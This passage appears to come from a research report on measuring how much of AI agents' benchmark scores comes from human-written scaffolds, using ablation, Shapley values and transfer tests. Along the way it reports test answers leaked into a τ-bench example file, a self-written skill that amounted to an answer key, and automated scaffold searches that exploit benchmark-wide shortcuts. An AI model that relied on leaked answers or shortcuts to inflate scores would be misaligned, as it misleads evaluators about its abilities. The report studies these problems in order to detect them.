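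The small scaffold also scores well with current models. When its makers released it in July 2025, it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% with the same scaffold. A hundred lines can't contain fixes for hundreds of unrelated faults, so nearly all of that rise must have come from the models. Some of it may not reflect general ability, because the tasks are old and public, and Dan and colleagues say it became hard to rule out that models had seen them in training.

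On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2, Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of 642 tasks and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent solves 97.5%. The gap is wider on the 51 hardest tasks, 98.0% against 88.2%, but the two systems use different models as well as different scaffolds. In mini-SWE-agent, which is a small scaffold, five models scored from 52.9% to 88.2% on those hardest tasks.

*LoLBench* (2026), a test of long changes to large software systems, ran Opus 5 in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The model solved 14 tasks in each, but in mini-SWE-agent, the smaller scaffold, it took 3.2 times as long, generated five times as much text and cost 2.8 times as much. Fourteen solved tasks are limited evidence, but the result fits what the source code suggests, which is that Claude Code's half a million lines mostly add convenience and efficiency.

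Less capable models seem to have benefited more from larger scaffolds. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports that its more elaborate scaffold reached 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 4 Sonnet, while mini-SWE-agent reached 70.6% with the stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The developers tested their own product, so the figure deserves some caution.

Line counts also don't show who wrote the code. *SDAD* gives no estimate of how much of Claude Code came from AI, because nobody has published an audited study of the labour. Several scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues examined now store notes or skills that the agent wrote for itself, and counting those files will overstate the human contribution.

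### One sentence can decide a task

A single sentence can determine whether an agent passes a task, even though half a million lines can leave the number of solved tasks unchanged. In one of the tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired, the agent had to report the name of an application. Two of the four agent setups they tried followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample", and the instructions didn't say to leave off ".app". Dan and colleagues repaired the task by adding that instruction.

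A small amount of control code can also account for most of a system's score. In ComtradeBench, the trade-records test, Zhang and colleagues found that a script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for the scaffolded systems built on Kimi and Claude, so the scaffold's control rules accounted for nearly all of the score. The official scoring gave invented records the same mark as correct ones, so these scores overstate how well the systems performed. Even so, a near-top score required very little code.

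Even generic supporting code occasionally affects a result. Kapoor and colleagues found that LiteLLM, a library that many scaffolds use to contact models, identified models with adjustable reasoning effort by matching their names against a pattern. The pattern fitted only OpenAI's older o-series, so scaffolds that relied on LiteLLM couldn't use the setting with GPT-5 until someone updated the library.

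The objection that size is the wrong thing to measure is right about effect. Suppose a model would drop ".app" half the time without being told, and always once a sentence tells it to. By the probability measure of the previous section, that sentence is worth one bit, because it doubles the chance of the right answer. A person who supplied one such bit for each of 600 tasks would add only 600 bits and could still double the score.

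A low count correctly reflects how little information the sentence contains, but it doesn't measure the sentence's effect. It can't show whether the model would have found the missing bit by itself, and general agency depends on that ability. A low total is therefore good evidence that people didn't write out the solutions, but poor evidence that they didn't steer the model. When the task-specific text is short, it makes sense to print it in full next to the score, as ARC Prize did with its 40 words, so that readers can look for the decisive hint themselves.

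### Test answers among the examples

Worked examples need a closer look than the rest of the inventory because an example can be a test question with its answer attached. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) warned that this is a more serious problem for agents than test data leaking into a model's training. Agent tests often have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can program knowledge of them directly into the scaffold.

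Kapoor and colleagues encountered a case of this the following year. τ-bench is a simulated customer-service test, and in its airline section agents handle requests such as changing a booking. The official code includes a "few-shot" agent, which loads demonstrations from a file and shows them to the model before it starts. They used this agent for all their initial τ-bench runs, which cost about $1,000. Afterwards, they had a language model search the logs for odd behaviour and discovered that the file contained examples from the test set. They called the accuracy figures meaningless and excluded every result from that scaffold. This removed 12 pairings of model and scaffold and 550 transcripts from their log analysis alone.

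An ordinary inventory would have listed the file as a handful of demonstrations. Its length didn't reveal the problem, and neither did its source, since the file came from the test's own repository. Comparing each example with the test questions would have caught it before anyone spent the money.

The agent is still in use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) lists it among the agents on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, and Zhang and colleagues ran it in 2026 as one of four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Anyone using those results should check which version of the examples file the agent ran with.

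### Putting human input on the record

Outsiders can make such checks only if developers publish what they supplied. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a framework for this called Model, Scaffold and World Reference, which splits the explanation of a result into three domains. Its reporting template has four headings: Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. Separating an agent's surroundings from its scaffold is useful because gains often come from the workspace and the knowledge the agent can reach, which a count of the scaffold's text leaves out.

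*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for a similar list, covering prompts, memory, tools, retries and the programs that check the agent's work. It also calls for reporting how often people intervened during a run. Any account of human contribution should include these interventions, since they may not be recorded in the scaffold's files.

Two other proposals grade the kind of help instead of measuring its size. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) suggests a scale with five levels: an open instruction, a broad prompt, a list of skills, an executable skill card and a scripted pipeline. Zhang and colleagues propose labelling every score with one of three levels, based on how many of the critical decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. Such grades would flag the ComtradeBench script, which would seem trivial by line count, but not the τ-bench examples,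 because a leaked answer would get the same grade as an honest demonstration.

The oldest of these proposals fits general agency best. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argue that researchers should report an AI result together with what it cost. Their list of costs includes data, expert knowledge, software, computation, calendar time and "manipulation", their term for human labour such as teaching a robot. They separate the system cost $C$, which developers pay once, from the application cost $C^j$, which somebody pays again for each new use $j$. For $n$ uses the total is

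$$C + \sum_{j=1}^{n} C^j$$

As $n$ grows, the average cost per use approaches the average application cost. Work on a generic scaffold goes into $C$, and preparation for each new task goes into $C^j$. General agency then means that the human part of $C^j$ stays close to zero. This also makes it easier to tell generic work from task-specific work, because the evaluator only has to ask whether people had to repeat the work for the next task.

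Their example is DeepMind's series of Go-playing programs. People gave these programs features such as legal moves and a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones. Those features need no further human work when the program plays another match, but people may have to supply new ones to adapt it to a different game.

Developers have rarely kept accounts of what people contributed to their systems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that the papers on the Go programs and their successors gave only a partial record of the built-in knowledge. Developers fully recorded this knowledge for three of 20 systems that play Atari games, and they left out the human labour for nearly all 20.

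## Removing parts of a scaffold to see what each contributes

The size of a part is a poor guide to its effect on the score, but an evaluator can measure the effect directly by ablation. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, define the marginal contribution of part $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = \Phi(\mathcal{H}) - \Phi(\mathcal{H}_{-i})$$

The marginal contribution of part $i$ is $\Phi(\mathcal{H}) - \Phi(\mathcal{H}_{-i})$, where $\Phi$ is the score, $\mathcal{H}$ is the full scaffold, and $\mathcal{H}_{-i}$ is the same scaffold with part $i$ removed or replaced by something neutral. If a system solves 55% of its tasks with a set of notes and 40% without them, the notes' marginal contribution is 15 points. A negative value means the system does better without the part.

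Replacing part of a scaffold with something neutral is often safer than just removing it, because removal can have side effects. If someone deletes a tool but leaves the instruction to use it, the model will waste turns on errors. Deleting three pages of advice also leaves the model with less to read. *SkillCenter* (2026), a study of a large library of written procedures for agents, used placebo text to check for this effect of length. On tasks that the models could mostly do already, adding procedures from the library slightly lowered the pass rate. Adding the placebo had much the same effect, so the drop came from the extra text itself rather than the content of the procedures.

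The definition also requires that each part can be removed separately. Suppose a single prompt contains instructions for the model to keep track of what it knows, choose a move, criticise the choice and revise it. Deleting the sentence about criticism may also change how the model chooses its moves, because it does all four jobs in one reply. The change in score therefore measures the effect of the sentence, but not how much of that effect is due to self-criticism. Jung and Son call this kind of scaffold bundled. In a layered scaffold, each job has its own code with its own inputs and outputs, and switching one off leaves the code for the others unchanged.

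### Four layers of a Battleship player

Jung and Son built a layered scaffold for a version of the game Battleship. The board has 64 cells, 14 of which contain ships. The player has 40 shots and can ask up to 15 questions about regions of the board, and some of what it observes is wrong. Each version of the scaffold played 18 boards three times, for a total of 54 games. The layers build on one another:

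1. Belief tracking maintains 500 guesses at the layout and fires at the cell most likely to contain a ship. It asks no questions.
2. Planning scores every possible shot and question by how much it should narrow down the layouts. It saves questions for the early game, to find the right region, and the late game, to finish off a cluster.
3. Reflection tracks how well the scaffold's predictions are doing. If confidence stays low, it applies one of several prewritten changes of tactics.
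4. The last layer lets a language model write that change of tactics.

For comparison, Jung and Son also had several language models play without any of these layers, choosing every move themselves.

| Player | Turns with a model call | Games won | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 0% | 27 | 50.0% | 37.1–62.9 |
| + planning | 0% | 40 | 74.1% | 61.1–83.9 |
| + reflection, switched off | 0% | 31 | 57.4% | 44.2–69.7 |
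| + reflection, switched on | 0% | 30 | 55.6% | 42.4–68.0 |
| + revisions by a model | 4.3% | 29 | 53.7% | 40.6–66.3 |
| gpt-5-mini without the layers | 100% | 42 | 77.8% | 65.1–86.8 |

Planning added 24.1 points without calling a model. The intervals for the first two rows overlap slightly, between 61.1 and 62.9, although Jung and Son say they don't. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 42 points, so planning very likely helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

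The drop from 40 wins to 31 is harder to interpret. It appeared when Jung and Son added the reflection layer, even with reflection switched off, because adding it also changed the rules for asking questions. The average number of questions fell from 11.9 per game to 8.0. Although the scaffold was designed for clean ablation, this step didn't isolate the effect of reflection. The fair test, switching reflection on and off with everything else fixed, showed a difference of one game.

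Jung and Son think that reflection helps on some boards and hurts on others, and that these effects cancel out. Targeting accuracy did improve considerably on some boards and worsen on others. But each board had only three games, and their chart covers just 12 of the 18 boards. They recovered those 12 from lists of top and bottom results, so chance and selection could account for much of the pattern.

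The result for the last layer is weak evidence about language models in general. The model was small, with about nine billion parameters, and could act only when the confidence rule allowed it. The 4.3% therefore reflects that rule as much as it reflects a player's need for a model. In an early run of 18 games, letting the model write revisions raised the win rate from 50.0% to 61.1%, but over 54 games it lowered the rate from 57.4% to 53.7%.

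The bottom row of the table is the most important for measuring the human contribution. The planning layer contains a good deal of human-written knowledge about how to search a Battleship board, and on this evidence it added about 24 points to a scaffold with no model. But gpt-5-mini did about as well without it. The weaker gpt-5-nano won only 16 games, and Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model that doesn't reason before answering, won none. Jung and Son acknowledge that Battleship suits hand-written probability rules unusually well, and they tested no other game.

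### When two parts do the same job

Jung and Son define a part's contribution by removing it, but their results show what each layer added to the ones before it. These two measures can differ greatly when parts overlap. Suppose A is a tool that tests the model's work, B is a written checklist, and they catch many of the same mistakes. The system scores 20 with neither, 50 with A alone, 40 with B alone and 55 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 30, but removing A from the full system lowers it by only 15.

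| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from the full system | 55 − 40 = 15 | 55 − 50 = 5 | 20 |
| Add to the bare system | 50 − 20 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 50 |
| Shapley average | 22.5 | 12.5 | 35 |

The two parts together raise the score by 35 points. Removing each one separately lowers the score by a total of only 20 points, because the remaining part still provides the benefit they share. Adding each one separately raises it by a total of 50, which counts the shared benefit twice. If the parts overlapped completely, removing either one would leave the score unchanged, and a careless reader might delete both.

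The third row uses a rule from game theory, due to Lloyd Shapley, for dividing a joint payoff. It adds the parts in every possible order and averages what each one brings when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(B_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(B_{\pi,i})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $\pi$ is an order, $B_{\pi,i}$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the score. With two parts, A and B, there are only two orders. A adds 30 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 22.5. B adds 20 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its credit is 12.5. The credits always add up to the real gain, which here is 35 points.

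Splitting the shared 15 points equally is a convention, though, and isn't always the right one for measuring human contribution. If A is a generic tool and B is advice someone wrote for this task, the evaluator wants to know how much the advice adds once the tool is in place, which is 5 points. The same issue came up with the theoretical definition, where it made sense to count the model's own knowledge before the scaffold's.

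*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) claims to be the first work to apply Shapley's rule to the parts of language-model agents. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) applied it to five common parts: tools, memory, and separate prompts for planning, step-by-step reasoning, and self-criticism. Liu tested all 32 combinations with the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. With performance scored from 0 to 1, the Shapley value was 0.177 for tools and 0.028 for step-by-step reasoning. For planning it was −0.029, which means that adding planning lowered the score on average. Over ten repetitions, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five parts together scored 0.177.

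In Liu's data, adding up a fixed effect for each part explained about 92% of the variation between combinations, largely because the tools mattered much more than anything else. Overlap causes more trouble when the parts are of similar value. For example, *Learning from Research* (2026) reports that in automated scaffold search, swapping in a part that scored lower by itself raised the whole system's score from 80.7% to 84.8%.

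Testing every combination soon becomes expensive, since ten parts would need 1,024 versions of the scaffold. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses a standard shortcut from experimental design. For four parts, it runs eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that interactions between pairs don't distort the estimate for any single part. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) includes or omits each written procedure at random and compares the runs that had it with those that didn't. It warns that a procedure can appear useless on average when it helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

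Many published ablations are too small to support a ranking of parts. *SHarP* (2026) removed parts one at a time from several agents, with 30 to 50 tasks each and one attempt per task. It tested six parts of a shopping agent, and only removing periodic replanning lowered the score significantly at the usual 5% level. With six tests, there is about a 26% chance of at least one such result even if none of the parts matters. *YouRA* (2026), a study of a research agent, made 30 paired comparisons for each of four parts. It concludes that all four contribute but that there isn't enough data to rank them. In *Asclepius* (2026), a study of clinical agents, the part with the largest overall gain added almost nothing on the cases held back for testing.

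### Written procedures, supplied and withheld

Most of the parts discussed so far combine knowledge with tools or control code. An experiment can isolate knowledge by varying only a set of files and keeping the rest of the system fixed. SkillsBench does this with "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when they seem relevant. One skill, for estimating flood risk from river records, gives the statistical distribution that American hydrologists use and the software functions that fit it.

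*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 84 tasks, for 7,308 valid runs. Skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, and every system gained at least 13.6 points. Asking five of the systems to write down their own procedures before starting lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average. The revised *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 87 tasks and 18 systems. Curated skills raised the average from 33.9% to 50.5%, and the gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Three systems that wrote their own skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with none.

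Judging by the logs, the gap between curated and self-written skills has several possible causes besides knowledge that only people could supply. In the revised test, one session wrote the skills and a fresh session then tried the task. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues checked from two of the systems, the second session never opened the files. In another case, writing the skills used up the whole attempt. One self-written skill did assume that a 3D scan was in millimetres, which threw off the answer by a factor of 1,000, but the organisers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success for self-written skills came from a file listing the exact items that the grader would check, so it was closer to an answer key than to a procedure.

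It is also unclear how specific the curated skills are to the test. The rules prohibit expected outputs, task-specific file names and constants copied from the task. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review* found that, in the first version, every skill file it examined was supplied by whoever wrote the task. A skill for comparing hedge funds' holdings mentioned the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. This task has one of the largest gains in the revised results, from 0% to 68.5%, although the file may have changed by then. The review proposes that one person write the task and another, who sees only a general description of it, write the skill, which would make it much harder to tailor the file to the test.

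The average gain also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. The organisers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the 16.6 points are an average over tasks where written procedures are known to help. The agent also gets the right skill for each task without searching a large collection. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a more realistic test in which agents choose from an installed library of skills, with and without memory of earlier work.

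SkillsBench did not test placebo text, and Li and colleagues concede that some of the gain could come from having more context of any kind. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because the 22 tasks with the shortest skills gained 19.0 points, while the five with the longest gained only 0.7. This isn't a controlled comparison, since different tasks had different skills. Skills also lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases by prescribing an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, so adding correct knowledge can lower performance.

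### Conventions nobody could guess

If a file contains real professional knowledge, the model may already know part of it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* by inventing some of the knowledge. In one task, the agent calculates the cost of a product from its components. A separate file states the company's private conventions, such as a 12% overhead that compounds at each level of assembly and a price of zero for any component without a listed price. The instruction mentions only an established in-house specification. It also tells the agent to use common conventions if it finds no specification, so an agent without the file still submits an answer.

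The instruction is byte-for-byte identical in both conditions. Across 15 tasks with five runs each, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 51 of 75 runs with the file and none of 75 without it. To check whether the content mattered, Tian and colleagues gave the agent a file for the costing task that looked the same but had three wrong conventions. The agent failed all five runs, though it had passed all five with the correct file. On another task, they cut the file from 4,379 bytes to 1,078 and the agent still passed every run, so at most about 8,600 bits of text were enough to take it from failing every run to passing every run.

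Even with the file, the agent failed every run on three of the tasks. A second system, Qwen3.6-Plus in the OpenCode scaffold, passed only 17 of 75 runs with the files, and none of its ten runs on two tasks that Tian and colleagues examined further. They put the file and the task data for those two tasks into an ordinary conversation, using a smaller set of contracts for one of them. The model stated every convention correctly and produced the right answer in all 20 conversations, so the failures in the scaffold probably came from finding files, using tools or formatting the output. An ablation in that scaffold would have shown no benefit from the files on those two tasks, even though the model could use their contents.

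*SkillCenter* obtained a similar result with 260 small tasks based on arbitrary rules. When given the rules, three of the four models it names passed at least 98% of the tasks, while the fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 72%.

These experiments isolate knowledge better than SkillsBench does, but their large effects are a poor measure of general agency. No model could work out by reasoning that a company's overhead is 12%, and a capable new employee would also have to ask. Some of Tian and colleagues' tasks withhold code for a difficult calculation, which a strong enough model could work out for itself, so failing one of those is better evidence of a gap in the model's ability. The overall result of 68% against 0% includes both kinds of task. The experiment is also small, with five runs in each condition, and the automated checks for leaked conventions cover only nine of the 15 tasks.

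### Dependence on a part is specific to the model

An ablation can show that one model, in one scaffold and on one set of tasks, depends on a part, but not that the part holds task knowledge. In Liu's experiment, the most valuable part was access to tools, and the two context settings that tripled OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 contain no facts about any game. To find out whether a part holds task knowledge, someone still has to read it or try it on other tasks. The choice of tasks can also reverse the result. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a module that explores extra branches raised the score by 2.8 points on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but lowered it from 73.0 to 71.4 on a software-engineering test.

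An ablation on one model also doesn't show whether a stronger model would need the part. Liu found that adding self-criticism to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding all four other parts to the tools made almost no difference. He ran the larger models only once on each combination, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they give no reason to expect a part to help every model equally.

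The revised SkillsBench results vary in a similar way. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, gained only 4.1 points from curated skills, while GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 and the much stronger GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 in the same scaffold. A model may have to be fairly capable before it can use written advice at all, and a very capable one may already know most of it, so a small gain could have either explanation. The gain also depends on the rest of the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from the skills in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands.

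For general agency, repeating the same ablation with stronger and stronger models is more informative than measuring one model very precisely. If removing the human-written knowledge lowers the score less with each new model, and the scores without it keep rising, the models are becoming less dependent on that help. The Battleship study lacks one run needed for such a comparison. Jung and Son tested the planning rules without a model and gpt-5-mini without the planning rules, but they didn't test the two together. That run would show whether the rules still add anything for a model that can already plan.

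## Carrying one scaffold to tasks it was not built for

Trying a scaffold on other tasks can help distinguish task knowledge from support that is useful across tasks, which an ablation alone can't do. A hint about one airline's booking form won't help with another form, but a command line should still help wherever a model can use code.

The evaluator can change the tasks, the kind of task or the model. Testing on new tasks of the same kind, such as other faults in the same software projects, shows whether the scaffold contains knowledge about particular tasks. Testing on a new kind of task, such as booking flights instead of repairing software, shows whether it contains knowledge about the original kind of task in general. Changing the model while keeping the tasks shows only whether the scaffold suits one model's behavior. A scaffold can work with many models and still be full of task knowledge.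 For example, ARC Prize's scaffold that replays a human's moves would complete the public games with any model but would be useless on every other game.

### The transfer ratio

The design tasks are the ones that the builders had in view, or that an automated search used for feedback. Keeping the model fixed, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the scaffold under study, $\mathcal{H}_0$ a generic scaffold and $\Phi$ the score. The transfer ratio is the gain on new tasks divided by the gain on design tasks:

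$$\frac{\Phi_{\text{new}}(\mathcal{H}) - \Phi_{\text{new}}(\mathcal{H}_0)}{\Phi_{\text{design}}(\mathcal{H}) - \Phi_{\text{design}}(\mathcal{H}_0)}$$

Suppose a scaffold adds 40 points on its design tasks, 10 points on held-out tasks of the same kind (ones nobody used while building it) and 2 points on unrelated tasks. The ratio is 10/40 = 0.25 for held-out tasks and 2/40 = 0.05 for unrelated ones. Roughly speaking, 30 of the 40 points depend on knowledge of the particular design tasks, 8 on knowledge of that kind of task, and 2 on generic support.

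This reading assumes that all three sets of tasks leave the same room for improvement, and that the model can make equal use of support on each. Real tests often violate one of these assumptions. The ratio also becomes erratic when the gain on the design tasks is small, so reports should include both gains beside it.

### Three games and the other twenty-two

ARC Prize commissioned a test of this kind before it released ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then ran the scaffolds on the full public set of 25, which the researchers couldn't access at the time. A team from Duke University built a scaffold that lets the model write Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves. The scaffold solved all three games it was built around in about as many actions as people need.

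*ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from the full set, both with Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0% without the Duke scaffold and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the scaffold. ARC Prize calls this clear evidence that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones.

Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three design games, and according to ARC Prize, the scaffold's builders had seen neither. The 97.1% is therefore a success on an unseen game, and the two results show that the scaffold transferred unevenly. They don't show a gap between seen and unseen games. To show one, ARC Prize would have to compare the scores on the design games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) with an average over the other 22.

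ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* allows a rough version of that comparison. It lists the Duke team's scaffold, under the name Read-Grep-Bash Agent, at 50.2% on the full public set. Even if the scaffold scored 100% on all three design games, it must have averaged about 43% on the other 22 to reach that total. Frontier models scored 0.5% or less on ARC Prize's official test at release, so nearly all of that 43% is probably gain from the scaffold, which puts the transfer ratio at 0.43 or higher. The team reported the score itself, the entry doesn't name a model, and the team may have changed the scaffold after seeing more games. But if the figure is right, much of the benefit carried over to games the team had not built the scaffold for.

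Later results suggest that the contrast between TR87 and BP35 has more to do with the games than with the Duke scaffold. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran two newer models on all 25 public games, each in four scaffolds. Scores on BP35 never exceeded 8.8% in any of the eight combinations of model and scaffold, while scores on TR87 ranged from 0% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 71.4% on TR87 in plain Claude Code, a coding scaffold with no knowledge of that game. Opus 4.6 may have scored 0% on TR87 only because it lacked a way to run code and keep records. On BP35 it was probably too weak for any generic support to help, and a score that stays at zero is not evidence of what the scaffold contains.

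A design like Duke's has also done well on private games, which competitors can't see. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, which is scored on such games, to Tufa Labs' "The Duck", a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, "similar to the Duke Harness". The idea of letting a model write code about its own history has therefore transferred to unseen games, although this doesn't show that every detail of the Duke scaffold would.

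### Scaffolds that a search wrote

In an automated scaffold search, an AI agent repeatedly runs the tasks, reads the logs, and edits the scaffold's prompts, tools or memory. A transfer test can detect task knowledge in a scaffold whether a person or a search put it there, so a low ratio alone doesn't establish a human contribution.

Wang and colleagues tested one such method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), with three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They first ran the search and the final test on the same tasks, and gave the search the results of each task's automatic checks. The average success rate on a single attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7%, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 79.0% of tasks. But with the original scaffold, models that could revise their work over five attempts reached 87.1%, so extra attempts explain most of the apparent benefit.

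They then split the tasks, using 45 for the search, 10 to choose among the resulting scaffolds and 34 for the final test. The average on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the search overfits severely, meaning that it learns tricks for the tasks it sees, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The single-attempt gain on the search's own tasks was only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose on other tasks. With 34 test tasks and two runs of each, one run is worth about 1.5 points, and a real gain of several points could easily go unnoticed. They also point out that scores on Terminal-Bench may not depend much on the scaffold, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve. A transfer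 ratio computed from these results would mean little, because it would divide a gain of zero by a gain of 2.1 points.

A search with stricter rules has had better results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, gave theirs 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. Their method bans any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of code from the project under repair. Each new rule must also come with a condition that tells the agent when to apply it on a task it has never seen. The method then adds reports in which the agent states where the scaffold got in its way, and finally a procedure for merging edits to the instructions with edits to the code. Zhang and colleagues added these features one at a time, which makes it possible to calculate a transfer ratio for each stage with GPT-5.4:

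| Search method | Gain on 50 design tasks | Gain on 450 held-out tasks | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 9.0 | 3.1 | 0.34 |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 8.0 | 6.8 | 0.85 |
| + reports from the agent | 12.0 | 4.2 | 0.35 |
| + merging procedure | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.73 |

The last two versions both gain 12 points on the design tasks, but one gains more than twice as much as the other on new tasks, so you couldn't tell them apart from the design score alone.

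The individual ratios are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. A gain of 12 points on 50 tasks is a difference of six tasks. If each task had one attempt and the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about −7 to 31 points. The gain of 8.8 points on 450 tasks is more certain, with an interval from about 2 to 15 points. The claim that the finished scaffold helps on new tasks is therefore safer than the claim that it keeps 73% of its benefit.

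Those new tasks are also very close to the old ones. Zhang and colleagues drew the 50 design tasks at random from the same set of 500. All 500 come from 12 Python projects, and 231 are from Django. A scaffold could come to suit Django's code without naming anything in it. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the scaffold on a different benchmark.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 3.4 points on the held-out tasks with the scaffold, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on GPT-5.4. But Sonnet gained 8 points on the 50 design tasks. The difference could be chance, since 8 points is only four tasks. It's also what one would expect if some knowledge of the design tasks had got past the ban, because that knowledge would help any model that can read it.

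### Shortcuts that every task shares

Held-out tasks don't protect against a trick that works throughout a benchmark. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, give an example from OfficeQA, where agents answer questions using 697 US Treasury bulletins from one series. In 95.2% of cases, a statement of units such as "in thousands of dollars" comes directly before a table. A search could therefore produce a scaffold that tells the model to read the line above the table. That rule works just as well on held-out questions, because they use the same documents, but it could fail on a report with a different layout.

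Their remedy is to change how the benchmark presents its tasks without changing the tasks. If a scaffold always searches document channel A first because the evidence is usually there, the evaluator can move documents between channels and leave every question, answer and document intact. Any gain that came from looking in channel A should then disappear, while a gain from better searching should remain.

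Their system, CHASE, runs this test repeatedly during a search:

1. One AI agent edits the scaffold to raise its score.
2. Another agent, the Challenger, writes code that changes the presentation in a way that might cancel the gain.
3. Automatic checks reject any change that affects the questions, the answers or the evidence.
4. CHASE runs the original and edited scaffolds on fresh tasks, with and without the change. If the edited scaffold loses enough of its advantage, later versions have to cope with that change too.

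A new presentation may make the tasks harder for both scaffolds, so we compare the edited scaffold with the original under each presentation. If $G$ is the edited scaffold's gain over the original under the usual presentation and $G_b$ is its gain under presentation $b$, the loss is $G - G_b$. In the first round on OfficeQA, the edited scaffold was 8.2 points ahead of the original on 49 questions. After the Challenger changed the format of the search results, it was 5.1 points behind.

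The clearest demonstration uses Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks in which Zhu and colleagues planted shortcuts that they could later remove. On 208 held-out tasks, a rival search method called HarnessEvolve raised the score from 81.9% to 93.6%. With the shortcuts removed, the original scaffold scored 15.2% and HarnessEvolve's scaffold scored 18.3%. The gain fell from 11.7 points to 3.0, and the 95% interval for the 3.0-point gain includes zero. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this drop, because all 208 tasks were already new to the search.

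CHASE's own scaffold gained 5.3 points with the shortcuts in place and 23.1 without them. The second gain is more than four times the first mostly because the original scaffold left 85 points to win without the shortcuts and only 18 with them. As a share of the points available, CHASE's gain was 29% with the shortcuts and 27% without them, so it was almost as effective without them. The same correction makes HarnessEvolve look worse, since its share falls from 65% to under 4%.

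The evidence from real benchmarks is weaker. Zhu and colleagues held out 21 hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and ran each one five times. A change in formatting cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points, while CHASE's gain fell from 11.4 to 10.5. The larger drop amounts to five runs out of 105. CHASE also had an advantage, because its search had already found that change and selected a scaffold to withstand it.

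Zhu and colleagues also tested the OfficeQA scaffolds on 90 questions about a different collection of documents. HarnessEvolve's scaffold scored 1.3 points above the original on held-out questions from the first collection but 3.0 points below it on the second. CHASE's scaffold scored above the original on both, by 0.9 points on the first and 3.3 on the second. On the new documents, CHASE's lead over HarnessEvolve is larger than chance would readily explain, but its lead over the original scaffold is small compared with the uncertainty in either score.

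They also tried their own implementation of the Harness Compass method on OfficeQA. The resulting scaffold scored 64.0% on held-out questions, below the original's 68.0%, although the intervals overlap widely. They ran a fresh search using the same rules, so the result doesn't show that the scaffold from SWE-bench would fail on OfficeQA. It does suggest that banning task-specific edits won't reliably produce a better scaffold on every benchmark.

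### Other kinds of task

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, took a scaffold to tasks much further from where it began. Their search keeps a store of what worked and what failed on earlier tasks, and uses it to adjust the scaffold for each new one. On 18 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, the finished scaffold raised GPT-5.3-Codex from 72.2% to 80.6%. They then ran it, without further searching, on six other test suites:

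| Test suite | Codex scaffold | MemoHarness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 70.6% | 76.5% | 5.9 |
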